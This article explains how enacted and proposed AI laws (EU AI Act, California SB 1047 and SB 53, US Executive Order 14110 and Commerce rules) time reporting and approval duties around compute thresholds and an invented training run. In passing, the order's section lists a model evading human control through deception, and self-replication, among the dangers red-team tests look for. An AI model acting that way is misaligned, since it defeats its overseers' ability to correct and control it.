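# Notification and approval before training in enacted and proposed AI laws

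## The stages of an AI model's life and the duties a law can attach to them

Laws on artificial intelligence (AI) begin to bind the companies that build it at different stages. Some require a developer to notify a government while it is still planning to train a large model. Others apply only when the finished model is released to the public, and a few bills and scholars' drafts would require a permit before training starts. These laws and proposals are recent. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, identifies President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 as the source of the first rule in force to single out models by the amount of computation that goes into them. President Trump revoked the order on entering office. The European Union adopted its AI Act in June 2024, and later that year California's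 governor vetoed an AI bill, SB 1047.

The timing of a legal duty matters because a developer has a budget and a plan before training, a partly trained model during training, and a product with users after release.

### How a developer makes a large model

A large AI model is a neural network, made of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number that engineers call a weight. Training automatically adjusts the weights in response to the model's mistakes on training examples.

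A developer first needs money. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of the resources for building a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The developer sets aside chips in its own data centres or rents them from a specialised provider, decides the model's size and design, and gathers, filters and cleans the training data. It may also test ideas in small experimental runs. The EU's legislators noted in the AI Act that training "takes considerable planning", including an early allocation of computing resources, and that a developer can therefore know before training ends how much computation it will use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) place that planning before the start of the main training run.

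The main run is the pre-training stage. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the model learns broad knowledge from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a "base model", which is capable but unpolished.

Post-training follows pre-training. In fine-tuning, engineers train the base model further on chosen material, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, they reward good outputs and penalise bad ones. They alternate between these techniques and tests until the model meets their specifications, so testing does not happen on a single date. Post-training has traditionally needed far less computation than pre-training, but since January 2025 a growing share of capability gains has come from post-training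 and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. A law that covers only pre-training therefore leaves out some of what makes current models powerful.

People then start to use the model, usually beginning with the developer's own staff. *Internal use* is a developer's own use of a model that it has not released. Definitions differ slightly on who can take part. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) cites one definition, by the researchers Acharya and Delaney, that allows a few outside experts whom the company admits, and another, from Meta, that covers only the company's own personnel. This stage can last months. OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before its public release, and OpenAI reported spending that time on safety research, risk assessment and further iteration.

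A company can also use a model in-house in ways it would never allow a customer to. As *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out, outside customers get limited access to sensitive data and infrastructure, while an internal system may have full access to both. An internal system may also help build its successor. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has described the company's model Claude as "playing this very active role in designing the next Claude".

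*Release* means making the model available outside the developer, whether as a paid service or as weights that anyone can download. The term in EU law is "placing on the market". Some models may never be released. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which 20 participants gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models able to carry out AI research. Half expected companies to keep such models internal, and only a fifth expected public release. One participant predicted that companies would hold back their strongest model and use it to train cheaper ones for sale. The sample is small, but if that prediction is right, a duty that starts at release would never apply to the strongest model.

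Some proposals now would regulate how companies use their models internally. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, describes one that would require companies to evaluate an internal model before using it to develop the next. Others would reverse the usual order by requiring three to nine months of public use before a company may use the model for its own research. He doubts that the reversal would help, since ordinary public use may not reveal what a model would do with access to a laboratory's training systems.

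### Two terms: "before training" and FLOP

"Before training" means the period before the developer starts the training run, when no model exists. "Pre-training" is a machine-learning term for the first and largest phase of the training itself, which comes before fine-tuning. A developer that must report during pre-training, rather than before training, may therefore already have a model with dangerous abilities when it reports. Small experimental runs make it a separate legal question when training starts, which the next section covers.

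The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for decimals. *Training compute* is the total number of these operations in a training run. FLOP is often confused with FLOP/s, operations per second, which measures the speed of a chip. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled; FLOP/s would then be the reading on the speedometer. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, and 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

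Lawmakers favor training compute as a measure because a developer can estimate it before training. It grows roughly in proportion to the model's number of parameters (mostly its weights) multiplied by the number of training examples, and the developer chooses both. A *compute threshold* is the amount of training compute above which a law presumes that a model is powerful enough to regulate. Compute is an imperfect proxy for a model's abilities, but those abilities cannot be measured directly until the model exists.

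### Five kinds of duty

A legislature can attach any of five kinds of duty to any of these stages. The table gives them in rough order of strength.

| Duty | Who acts first, and how | Who can say no | What the authority's silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer tells an authority a fact, such as the size of a run | Nobody | Nothing: the developer may proceed |
| Filing (in China, *bei'an*) | The developer lodges documents | The authority, which may query the papers or decline to accept them | It depends on whether the law makes the developer wait for acceptance |
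| Safety protocol | The developer writes a plan for testing the model, limiting its risks and deciding when to stop, and follows it | The developer, under its own plan | Nothing: the duty binds without a reply |
| Approval (a licence or permit) | The developer applies | The authority | No permission, unless the law turns silence into consent |
| Prohibition | The legislature forbids the activity | The legislature already has | The ban stands |

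Scotland uses a tiered system of this sort for matters such as waste, water and radioactive substances. The Scottish Government's *Environmental Authorisations (Scotland) Regulations 2018* prohibit anyone from carrying on a regulated activity without authorisation. For the lowest risks, according to *Types of authorisation* from the Scottish Environment Protection Agency (SEPA), an operator need only obey published rules and need not contact anyone. At the next level, the operator notifies the agency, which does not decide whether to grant or refuse authorisation. A registration requires a simple assessment, for which the agency has 28 days, and a permit requires a rigorous one, for which it has four months.

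Under the 2018 text, even the notification took effect only when the agency told the operator that the entry was on its register, which the agency had to do within seven days. A drafter who wants a notification with no waiting has to leave out such a condition.

The safety protocol's place in the table is debatable. It ranks above filing because it governs how the developer trains and tests the model, whereas a filing only obliges the developer to submit documents. But an authority that can decline a filing may be able to stop a developer, while a safety protocol needs no approval from outside the company. In Scotland, rules that operators follow unsupervised rank lowest. The protocol's effect then depends largely on enforcement after the fact, and on whether the developer writes a plan that would ever require it to stop. Many developers already write such documents voluntarily. The *International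 AI Safety Report 2026* calls them Frontier AI Safety Frameworks and counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

Unlike everything above it in the table, approval starts from a ban. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Ruhl and Biber (2014) describe how the legislature first forbids an activity and then gives an agency discretion to allow it on the agency's terms. The burden depends on the type of permit. In a 2016 publication with the same title, Biber and Ruhl distinguish "specific permits", for which an agency investigates one applicant's plans in depth, from "general permits", which an agency issues for a whole category of activity without considering a particular applicant. A licence for AI training could take either form, and a general permit with light conditions might burden a developer less than a demanding safety protocol would. The approving body doesn't have to be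 a ministry. AI:FAR, a research programme at the University of Cambridge, proposes in its *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* that the developer of a high-risk model seek permission before training, either as a licence from a national regulator or as approval from a recognised peer-review process.

Approval laws differ most in what happens when the authority does not answer an application. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/123/EC* (2006), on services in the EU's internal market, normally grants the authorisation if the authority misses its deadline, which it may extend once for a complex case. Member states may depart from this rule for overriding reasons of public interest. The directive is not an AI law, but it shows that the effect of an approval requirement in a bill depends heavily on the clause on deadlines. An understaffed regulator lets every late case through if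 the law treats silence as consent, but can halt an industry by doing nothing if the law requires an explicit approval.

The strictness of a duty can vary independently of when it applies. For example, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, proposes five tiers of systems in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025), each with separate duties for training and deployment. A system strong in only one of autonomy, generality and intelligence could be trained without any duty but would face safety audits at deployment. If a system were strong in two, its developer would have to register with its national authority to train it. If it were strong in all three, the developer would need advance approval of a safety and security plan. Above 10^27 FLOP, both training and deployment would be prohibited until states agreed internationally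 to lift the cap.

This scheme's cap uses compute, which the developer can calculate before training. The tiers below the cap are harder to apply at that stage because they depend on traits of a system that does not exist yet, so somebody would have to forecast them.

### One invented run

The table gives a calendar for an invented training run. Later sections place each law on this calendar, which makes it easier to compare laws that begin to apply at different moments.

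| Day | Event | Training compute so far |
|---|---|---|
| −120 | The developer commits the computing capacity | 0 |
| 0 | Training starts, at a constant 2×10^24 FLOP a day | 0 |
| 5 | The total crosses 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 |
| 50 | The total crosses 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 |
| 100 | The training run ends | 2×10^26 |
| 110 | Internal use begins | 2×10^26 |
| 200 | Release | 2×10^26 |

Fine-tuning and testing begin on day 100, and for simplicity the calendar omits the compute they use. The totals 10^25 and 10^26 have their own rows because actual laws use them as thresholds.

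The figures are plausible for a large but not extreme run. A rate of 2×10^24 FLOP a day is about 2.3×10^19 a second. If each chip sustained 4×10^14 FLOP a second, the developer would need about 58,000 chips, which fits the "tens or hundreds of thousands" mentioned earlier. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks such numbers, lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, or two and a half times the invented total. Newer models may well have passed it.

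A hundred days is also about right. In a comment on the online post *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, an Epoch AI staff member said recent large runs had lasted up to 90 days, citing Meta's Llama 3. Epoch estimates that the length of runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and concludes in the same analysis that runs longer than roughly nine months don't make economic sense, because hardware and methods improve in the meantime. The constant daily rate is the least realistic assumption. Epoch's researchers believe that developers can add new chips in the middle of a run, and a developer that reached the same total by speeding up during the run would cross both thresholds later than days 5 and 50.

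A duty to report that a model *will* cross a compute threshold can begin months earlier than a duty to report that it *has*, because a developer knows its plans before it carries them out. In the calendar, the developer's plan on day −120 already shows a total of 2×10^26 FLOP. The developer therefore knows about 125 days before the model crosses 10^25 FLOP, and about 170 days before it crosses 10^26, that it can expect those crossings.

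The effect of an official deadline depends on when the developer applies. If an authority took all of Scotland's four months to decide on a permit, a developer that applied on day −120 would have its answer at about day 0, when training is due to start. If it applied on day −30, its chips would sit idle for about three months.

An authority that hears of the run on day −120 but cannot refuse it can still prepare, ask questions and perhaps persuade. If the authority can refuse on day 199, it can keep the model from the public, but by then the weights exist, someone could steal them, and the developer's staff have worked with the model for 89 days. It therefore matters, for each law and draft in the following sections, when the duty begins and whether the government can refuse.

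## What counts as training, and when it starts

The invented run's calendar works only if training has a first day and the developer can say how much computation it has used so far. For a real developer, both depend on the wording of the law. Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), set the earliest threshold. The EU's AI Act sets its own threshold, whose wording the European Commission's *Article 51* reproduces as of 27 July 2026, and the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain how to count towards it. The State of California has produced two texts, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) and *California SB 53* (2025). The second became law on 29 September 2025, the same day that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a federal bill, S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial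 Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025).

| Text | Threshold | Compute that counts | Words that fix the start | Who can change the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Over 10^26 operations; over 10^23 if the model trained mainly on biological-sequence data | Not specified | "Ongoing or planned" training | The Secretary of Commerce |
| AI Act, with the Commission's guidelines | Over 10^25 FLOP, cumulative | Pre-training, synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work that improves the model before deployment | The start of the large pre-training run, with an estimate due before it | The Commission, by delegated act |
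| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million; or a fine-tune of such a model with at least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million | Fine-tuning has its own threshold; otherwise not specified | "Before beginning to initially train" | From 2027, a state agency |
| SB 53 (enacted) | Over 10^26 operations | The original run plus fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications | The developer has "initiated the training" and "intends to use" enough compute | The legislature, after a yearly review |
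| S. 2938 (bill) | Over 10^26 operations | Not specified | "Taking steps to initiate a training run" | The Secretary of Energy, if Congress approves by joint resolution |

The American texts count both integer and floating-point operations, so a developer could not avoid coverage by training with integer arithmetic. None of the four texts lists "training" among its defined terms.

The Commission's guidelines come closest to defining the day training starts. Under them, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, though smaller experimental runs may come before it. A developer that tests ideas on small models in the months before that run has therefore not begun training in the EU's sense. The American texts probably lead to the same result, since a small test model is trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

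The verb tenses also make it harder to tell when the rules start to apply. Four of the texts describe a model that somebody *has* trained with more than 10^26 operations, and no model in the invented run fits that description until day 50. Other wording in each text brings the date forward, but by different amounts. Executive Order 14110 covered "planned" training, so it could apply from day −120. S. 2938 would apply to a developer from somewhere between day −120 and day 0, depending on whether a contract for chips is a step towards initiating a run, which the bill leaves open. The duties in SB 1047 had to be complete by day 0. Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has initiated training, and its intentions count, so a newcomer qualifies on day 0 rather than day 50. A company that has already trained one such model is a frontier developer throughout.

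Some laws also limit coverage by type of model. The AI Act's threshold applies only to general-purpose models. The guidelines' rough test for these is more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Their examples of models that are not covered despite using 10^24 FLOP include one that only plays chess and one that only models the weather. SB 53 similarly covers only "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and suit many tasks. SB 1047 and S. 2938 have no such condition, so a sufficiently large weather model would fall under either.

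The executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. The hypothetical developer's chips would perform that many operations in 72 minutes. The order did not define "primarily", so a developer that mixed genetic sequences with ordinary text could not be sure which threshold applied.

### Estimating compute before the run

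For large language models of the "dense" type, in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, the guidelines approximate training compute as

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting steps of arithmetic. To process a token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter (the "forward pass"). Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter (the "backward pass"). A model that uses only some of its parameters for each token needs less compute than the formula gives.

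Suppose the developer of the invented run plans a dense model with 1 trillion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens. Then

C ≈ 6 × 10^12 × 3.3×10^13 ≈ 2×10^26 FLOP.

The guidelines also allow an estimate based on the hardware, found by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. For 58,000 chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP a second and 40% utilisation, this again gives about 2×10^26 FLOP.

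The Commission accepts estimates that are off by up to 30%. This margin doesn't affect the invented run, because anything from 1.4×10^26 to 2.6×10^26 is above every threshold in the table. It does matter to a developer whose estimate is 8×10^24, because the true figure could be 1.04×10^25, just over the EU's threshold. Under the guidelines, such a developer is expected to keep tracking its total during and after training.

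Whether a run meets a dollar threshold depends on the price of compute as well as the amount. SB 1047 priced compute at average cloud rates at the start of training. The invented run uses about 139 million chip-hours, so it would cost over $100 million at any average rate above about 72 cents per chip-hour. A run of just over 10^26 operations on the same chips would need a rate of about $1.44 to reach that cost. As chips became cheaper to rent, models trained with the same amount of compute would drop out of the definition. The state agency could not have corrected this because, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, it could update the compute figures but not the monetary ones. The bill's inflation adjustment would also have raised the dollar figures.

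Executive Order 14110 also had a hardware threshold, which covered clusters of connected machines in one data centre with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. The invented developer's chips have a combined peak of 5.8×10^19, so they would fall below it while training a model at twice the order's main threshold for models. Many chips run faster with less precise numbers, but the order did not specify which precision to use for the maximum. Under the guidelines, every operation counts equally towards training compute, whatever its precision.

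### Hard cases

Suppose the developer stops training on day 40, at 8×10^25 FLOP, and resumes a month later from the saved weights. In the EU, the total carries over because the guidelines treat all later work by the same provider as part of the same model. Even for a "new" model that starts from existing weights, the total includes the compute used to produce those weights. If the developer instead discards the weights and starts again from random ones, the count appears to restart, because the guidelines exclude failed experiments that added only to the staff's knowledge.

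The American texts apply their thresholds to the model, not to a single run, so the compute from the two halves is probably counted together there too. But if the developer had honestly meant to stop at 8×10^25 and later changed its mind, SB 1047 would have required a safety protocol "before beginning to initially train" a model whose training had begun months earlier. SB 53 works better in this case because a developer falls under its definition upon deciding to continue.

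Suppose a developer uses 6×10^25 FLOP to pre-train a model and the same amount for reinforcement learning afterwards. SB 53 explicitly counts reinforcement learning, so the total is 1.2×10^26 FLOP, which is over the 10^26 threshold. The other American texts don't mention reinforcement learning. Because it adjusts the model's weights, it is hard to see how it could fall outside "training", but a developer would have room to argue that it does.

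This computation is also hard to count, because much of it goes into the model's attempts at a task, which the 6 × P × D formula doesn't capture. The guidelines include the compute spent on unpublished synthetic data even when the developer discards most of it. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps 10, all 100 count. The same reasoning should apply to failed attempts. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a reward model (a separate model that scores the outputs) and to run tests that only measure the model.

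A developer that decides after pre-training to add more reinforcement learning can't report it before training starts, because it already has a capable base model. No threshold in the table counts the computation that a finished model uses to answer. The definition of "computing power" in S. 2938 includes running a model, but the bill's threshold applies only to the power used to train one.

**Distillation.** In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a large "parent". The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent from the student's total. The compute used to generate the parent's text for the student may also be excluded, depending on whether that text is public.

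Suppose the trillion-parameter model from the worked example generates 10 trillion tokens, and the developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Training the student takes 6 × 3×10^10 × 10^13, or 1.8×10^24 FLOP, which is well under the EU threshold. Generating the tokens requires only forward passes, at about two operations per parameter per token, but with a trillion parameters this takes 2×10^25 FLOP. The guidelines count that compute if the data are private, which brings the student's total to about 2.2×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold. If the data are publicly accessible, the guidelines exclude the compute used to generate them, because it may be impossible to tell them from other public text. Two students with identical weights could therefore fall on opposite sides of the threshold solely because one's training data were publicly accessible and the other's were private.

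The student model is far too small to meet the American thresholds in either case. It also isn't a "derivative" under SB 1047, because that term covers only copies of a large model, and a student has its own weights.

**Fine-tuning by another firm.** The texts differ most on this case. The Commission's guidelines treat a firm that modifies another firm's model as the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the hypothetical model, that is about 6.7×10^25 FLOP. If the firm neither knows nor can estimate the original compute, and the original is a systemic-risk model, the test is instead a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3×10^24 FLOP, which is a twentieth of the figure for the hypothetical model. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach these levels.

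SB 1047 set a fixed threshold for fine-tunes. A fine-tune that used 5×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million would have made whoever trained it the developer of a new covered model, although the same fine-tune would fall below the EU's one-third threshold. The bill treated many smaller fine-tunes as derivatives, which the original developer's safety protocol would have had to cover. But the final wording applied the $10 million minimum to derivatives too, so on a literal reading a fine-tune that cost less was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

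Under SB 53, the fine-tuned model counts as a frontier model because the compute of the original run is included. But the firm that fine-tuned it probably isn't a frontier developer, because that definition depends on how much compute "the person" has used or intends to use. S. 2938 would cover anyone who "substantially modifies" an advanced system, but it sets no numerical threshold for what is substantial.

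### Which models the thresholds pick out

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimates took at least 10^25 FLOP to train, in a count that appears to date from mid-2025. In separate projections, it lists xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data over 10^26 FLOP. Extrapolating from a trend, it expects around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These projections cover only models that Epoch considers notable, so the total above a threshold that has been in place for years is probably higher.

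As training compute grows, a fixed threshold soon covers many more models. According to Epoch AI, only two models had used more than 10^23 FLOP in 2020, but developers released over 40 at that scale in 2023. If training compute grows fourfold a year, as Epoch assumed, the largest runs become ten times larger in about 20 months. Grok 4 used about fifty times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it had not changed by late July.

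The lag matters more in the EU because a model above the compute threshold is presumed to match or exceed the most advanced models, and the guidelines acknowledge that the capabilities of those models rise over time. A model trained today with 1.1×10^25 FLOP is unlikely to be among the most advanced, but the presumption holds until its provider persuades the Commission otherwise.

A compute threshold can also miss capable models. Better algorithms produce the same ability with less compute, and distillation transfers abilities from an existing model to a new one with less compute than developing them from scratch. A spring 2024 version of SB 1047 therefore had a second test. According to the California Senate's analysis, it covered a model if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations or met an alternative standard based on what could reasonably be expected of it. The final text relied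 on compute and cost. The legislature also narrowed SB 53 to exclude foundation models below the compute threshold, which the California Assembly's analysis lists among the changes made to address opposition. In the bill's findings, lawmakers acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future.

Epoch AI's counts can't establish how well compute predicts ability. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI estimates compute from the model's benchmark performance, so the two agree partly because one was derived from the other. The Commission's evidence gives modest support for using compute rather than model size. Among the small models it examined, one with 3.8 billion parameters took 7.5×10^22 FLOP to train, while one with 1 billion took 6.5×10^23, almost nine times as much. Ranking these models by parameters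 would therefore reverse their order by compute. The Commission did not compare what the two models could do, so this shows only that the measures differ. It says it may use benchmarks in future.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that a definition will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify this. Developers can predict training compute more easily than benchmark scores, but an outsider could check a developer's compute estimate only with access to its plans or its chips.

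## Reporting a planned training run: US Executive Order 14110

*Executive Order 14110* (Biden, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report their training plans and the size of their computing clusters. Section 4.2 gave the Secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose these duties. They required only notification, so no official could refuse permission to train. The order was in force for almost fifteen months.

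### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) applied to companies developing, or "demonstrating an intent to develop", potential dual-use foundation models. The order defines such a model as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters and can be used in many contexts. It must also perform well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if it has safeguards that try to block such uses.

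A developer can't be sure before training whether its model will fit this description. The order dealt with this by using the word "potential" and by setting an interim compute threshold, which applied until the Secretary set other technical conditions. A company planning a large enough run therefore had to report it even if it expected the model to be harmless.

The company had to describe any "ongoing or planned activities" related to training, developing or producing these models. It also had to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting the training process. These measures matter even before there are any weights to steal, because an intruder who tampers with the training data can change what the model learns.

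Once a model's weights existed, the company had to report who owned them, who possessed them and how it guarded them. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers attack a model to find its flaws and dangerous abilities. The order based these tests on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. Until that guidance existed, a company had to report results on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication only if it had run tests on those subjects.

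A separate duty covered anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster, even if they trained no models. They had to report the cluster's location and computing power. The government could therefore learn about a cluster before anyone had planned a particular training run on it. Officials could also use the reports to check on developers. If a cluster could support a very large run and nobody using it had reported one, officials would know whom to ask.

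### Why the Defense Production Act supports reporting and not approval

The order based these duties on the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Congress wrote to ensure that American industry could supply the national defence. Under the Act's main powers, the President can require companies to accept and prioritise federal contracts (Title I) and can offer loans, purchases and subsidies to increase production (Title III), according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

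Section 705 of the Act, titled *Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code, lets the President require reports from any person, inspect records and premises, and take sworn testimony, as "necessary or appropriate" to administer the Act. Since 2003, the section has expressly covered studies of industry's ability to support national defence. Officials must first define the purpose and scope of an inquiry and confirm that no responsible agency already has adequate data.

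Section 705 doesn't let the President make a developer wait for his response to a report before starting the reported activity. Titles I and III don't give him that power either, because they exist to get goods produced. The government might delay a private training run indirectly by placing a priority order for the same chips, but it would then be buying computing power rather than judging the safety of a model. A court can issue an injunction against a violation of the Act, so it could order a developer to submit a missing report, but training a model without permission doesn't violate the Act. Congress would have had to pass a new law to require approval before training.

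The Act's penalties are also modest. A person who wilfully fails to report faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial compared with a training run that costs more than $100 million, so prison is probably the stronger deterrent.

One legal objection to using the Act this way is that questions about self-replicating models and amateur bioweapons look more like safety regulation than a study of industrial capacity. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that ran the scheme, defended its authority in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). It said manufacturers were already putting AI into military equipment, signals-intelligence devices and cybersecurity software, so the government needed to know how many companies were developing the most capable models or planning to, and whether those models were reliable and hard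 to sabotage. The defence industry, it added, also had to prepare for hostile states and groups using such models.

The argument about supply fits the statute best, because the 2003 amendment authorises studies of supply. The argument about hostile use is weaker, since it could justify questioning almost any industry whose products an enemy might misuse. But the Act's definition of national defence includes homeland security, and section 705 gives the President wide discretion. A company challenging the reporting duty would probably have struggled.

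A broader complaint is that presidents use the Act for too many things. The Congressional Research Service notes that some members of Congress opposed its use for clean energy under Biden, and that some analysts think activities under the Act distort markets. These criticisms fit subsidies and purchases better than they fit a reporting requirement. The stronger practical objection to the AI scheme was that it depended on a presidential order, which the next president could revoke without Congress.

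### The proposed rule of September 2024

The bureau published its proposed rule on 11 September 2024. The rule would have made the order's "ongoing" reporting duty quarterly for US citizens, permanent residents and organisations, including their foreign branches, and for anyone located in the United States.

Notices were due on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October. A company had to send one if it was conducting a training run above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. For example, a notice due on 15 April had to include activities planned up to 15 October. The same schedule applied to large clusters.

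The notice could be brief because the bureau would follow it with detailed questions, which the company had 30 calendar days to answer. If the bureau told the company that its answers were incomplete, the company had 14 days to correct them. It had seven days to answer any request for clarification, though it could ask for more time. A company with nothing further to report had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop reporting.

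The questions had to cover the subjects in the order, but they could go further. The bureau added a category for other information about safety, reliability or risks to national security. In its preamble, the bureau attributed this category to section 4.2(a) of the order, but that section does not contain it. Under this category, officials could have asked a developer what would make it stop a run, but they could not have required it to adopt a particular answer.

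The rule also defined training, which the order had not done. Training was any process by which a model "learns from data using computing power", expressly including reinforcement learning from human feedback. But the rule's threshold applied to a training run, whereas the order's had applied to a model. A developer that split 1.2×10^26 operations equally between pre-training and reinforcement learning could therefore argue that these were two runs, each below the 10^26 threshold.

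The bureau dropped the order's condition that a cluster's machines share a single data centre, and raised the required network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second. Two sites with a fast enough connection could therefore count as one cluster. A separate survey would cover models trained mainly on biological sequences.

The bureau estimated the total burden at 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. It thought between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. If there were 15, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or 83 hours a quarter, roughly two weeks of work for one person. The real figure would have depended on how many questions the bureau asked. The bureau also noted that the model threshold was higher than the training compute of all or virtually all models then in use. Many of the first notices would therefore probably have concerned planned runs.

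The bureau took comments until 11 October 2024 on the frequency of notices, the storage of sensitive answers and the thresholds. Responding for the Center for Data Innovation in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar (2024) objected that compute thresholds may miss high-performing models and that the rule could burden open-source projects. The first objection applies to any compute threshold. The second would matter most to a group that trained a very large model itself in order to publish it, because a small modification to an open model would use far less compute than the threshold.

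### The rule on the invented calendar

If the invented developer starts training on 1 September and the bureau sends its questions a week after each notice, the rule produces the following calendar.

| Day | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| −120 | 4 May | The developer commits the computing capacity |
| −48 | 15 July | The first notice of the planned run is due |
| −41 | 22 July | The bureau sends its questions |
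| −11 | 21 August | The answers are due |
| 0 | 1 September | Training starts |
| 44 | 15 October | The next notice is due; the run has used 8.8×10^25 FLOP |
| 100 | 10 December | The training run ends |
| 110 | 20 December | Internal use begins |
| 136 | 15 January | A further notice is due |
| 173 | 21 February | Answers to the January questions are due |
| 200 | 20 March | Release |

The bureau would learn of the run 48 days before training and receive detailed answers 11 days before. If it found those answers incomplete a week later, the corrections wouldn't be due until 10 days after the planned start. The developer could still start on schedule, since the rule did not require it to wait for the bureau to be satisfied.

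How much warning the government gets depends heavily on when the developer decides to train. A developer that committed its chips 120 days before training would give between 29 and 120 days' notice, depending on how soon the next quarterly deadline fell. If it gave only 29 days, the 30-day period for answering questions would run past the start of training. A developer that decided on 1 August to start on 1 September would not owe its first notice until 44 days after training began. Large runs usually need more than a month of planning, but a company with an idle cluster might not.

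The test results would arrive even later. The October questions could cover tests of a partly trained model, but questions about the finished model would come after the January notice. When those answers were due, staff would have been using the model internally for 63 days, and its release would be 27 days away.

### Foreign developers that rent American chips

The proposed rule did not cover a foreign company operating from abroad, even if it rented computing power from an American firm. Section 4.2(c) of the order addressed this case by directing the Secretary to propose requiring the cloud provider to report when a foreign customer arranged to train a large model whose abilities could help in cyberattacks.

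This part relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the President powers over foreign transactions during a declared emergency. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed the regulations on 29 January 2024. The full text is in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, as *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The proposal gave a provider 15 days to report a covered transaction. If the provider sold through a foreign reseller, the reseller had 15 days to tell the provider, which had to pass the report to the Commerce Department within 30 days of the transaction.

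The report would give the customer's identity and means of payment, the estimated number of operations, the run's expected start and end dates, the type of chip and the arrangements for protecting the weights. If the invented developer were foreign and signed a cloud contract on day −120, its provider's report would be due by day −105, or by day −90 if the developer used a reseller. The government could therefore learn about a foreign developer's run well before the same run by an American company, whose first notice in the example was due on day −48.

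The duty could also begin after training had started. In one of the bureau's examples, a provider agrees to train a model that does not meet the technical conditions, but adjustments during training give it reason to believe that the model will meet them. The transaction then becomes reportable. In another example, an American company invests in a foreign developer partly by giving it computing credits. The company must report the investment if it has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits for a covered model.

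The same proposal would have let the Secretary restrict or ban cloud accounts for foreign persons linked to malicious cyber activity, or for customers in countries with a significant number of such persons. This power came from *Taking Additional Steps to Address the National Emergency*, Trump's January 2021 executive order on foreign cyberattacks. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, so a determination made on day −105 could not bind the provider until day 75, when the hypothetical run would have used 1.5×10^26 FLOP. The power also depended on evidence about cyberattacks, so a dangerous training plan alone would not have been enough.

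The penalties for violations were much heavier than under the Defense Production Act. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a $100 million cloud contract, the maximum would be $200 million. A wilful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

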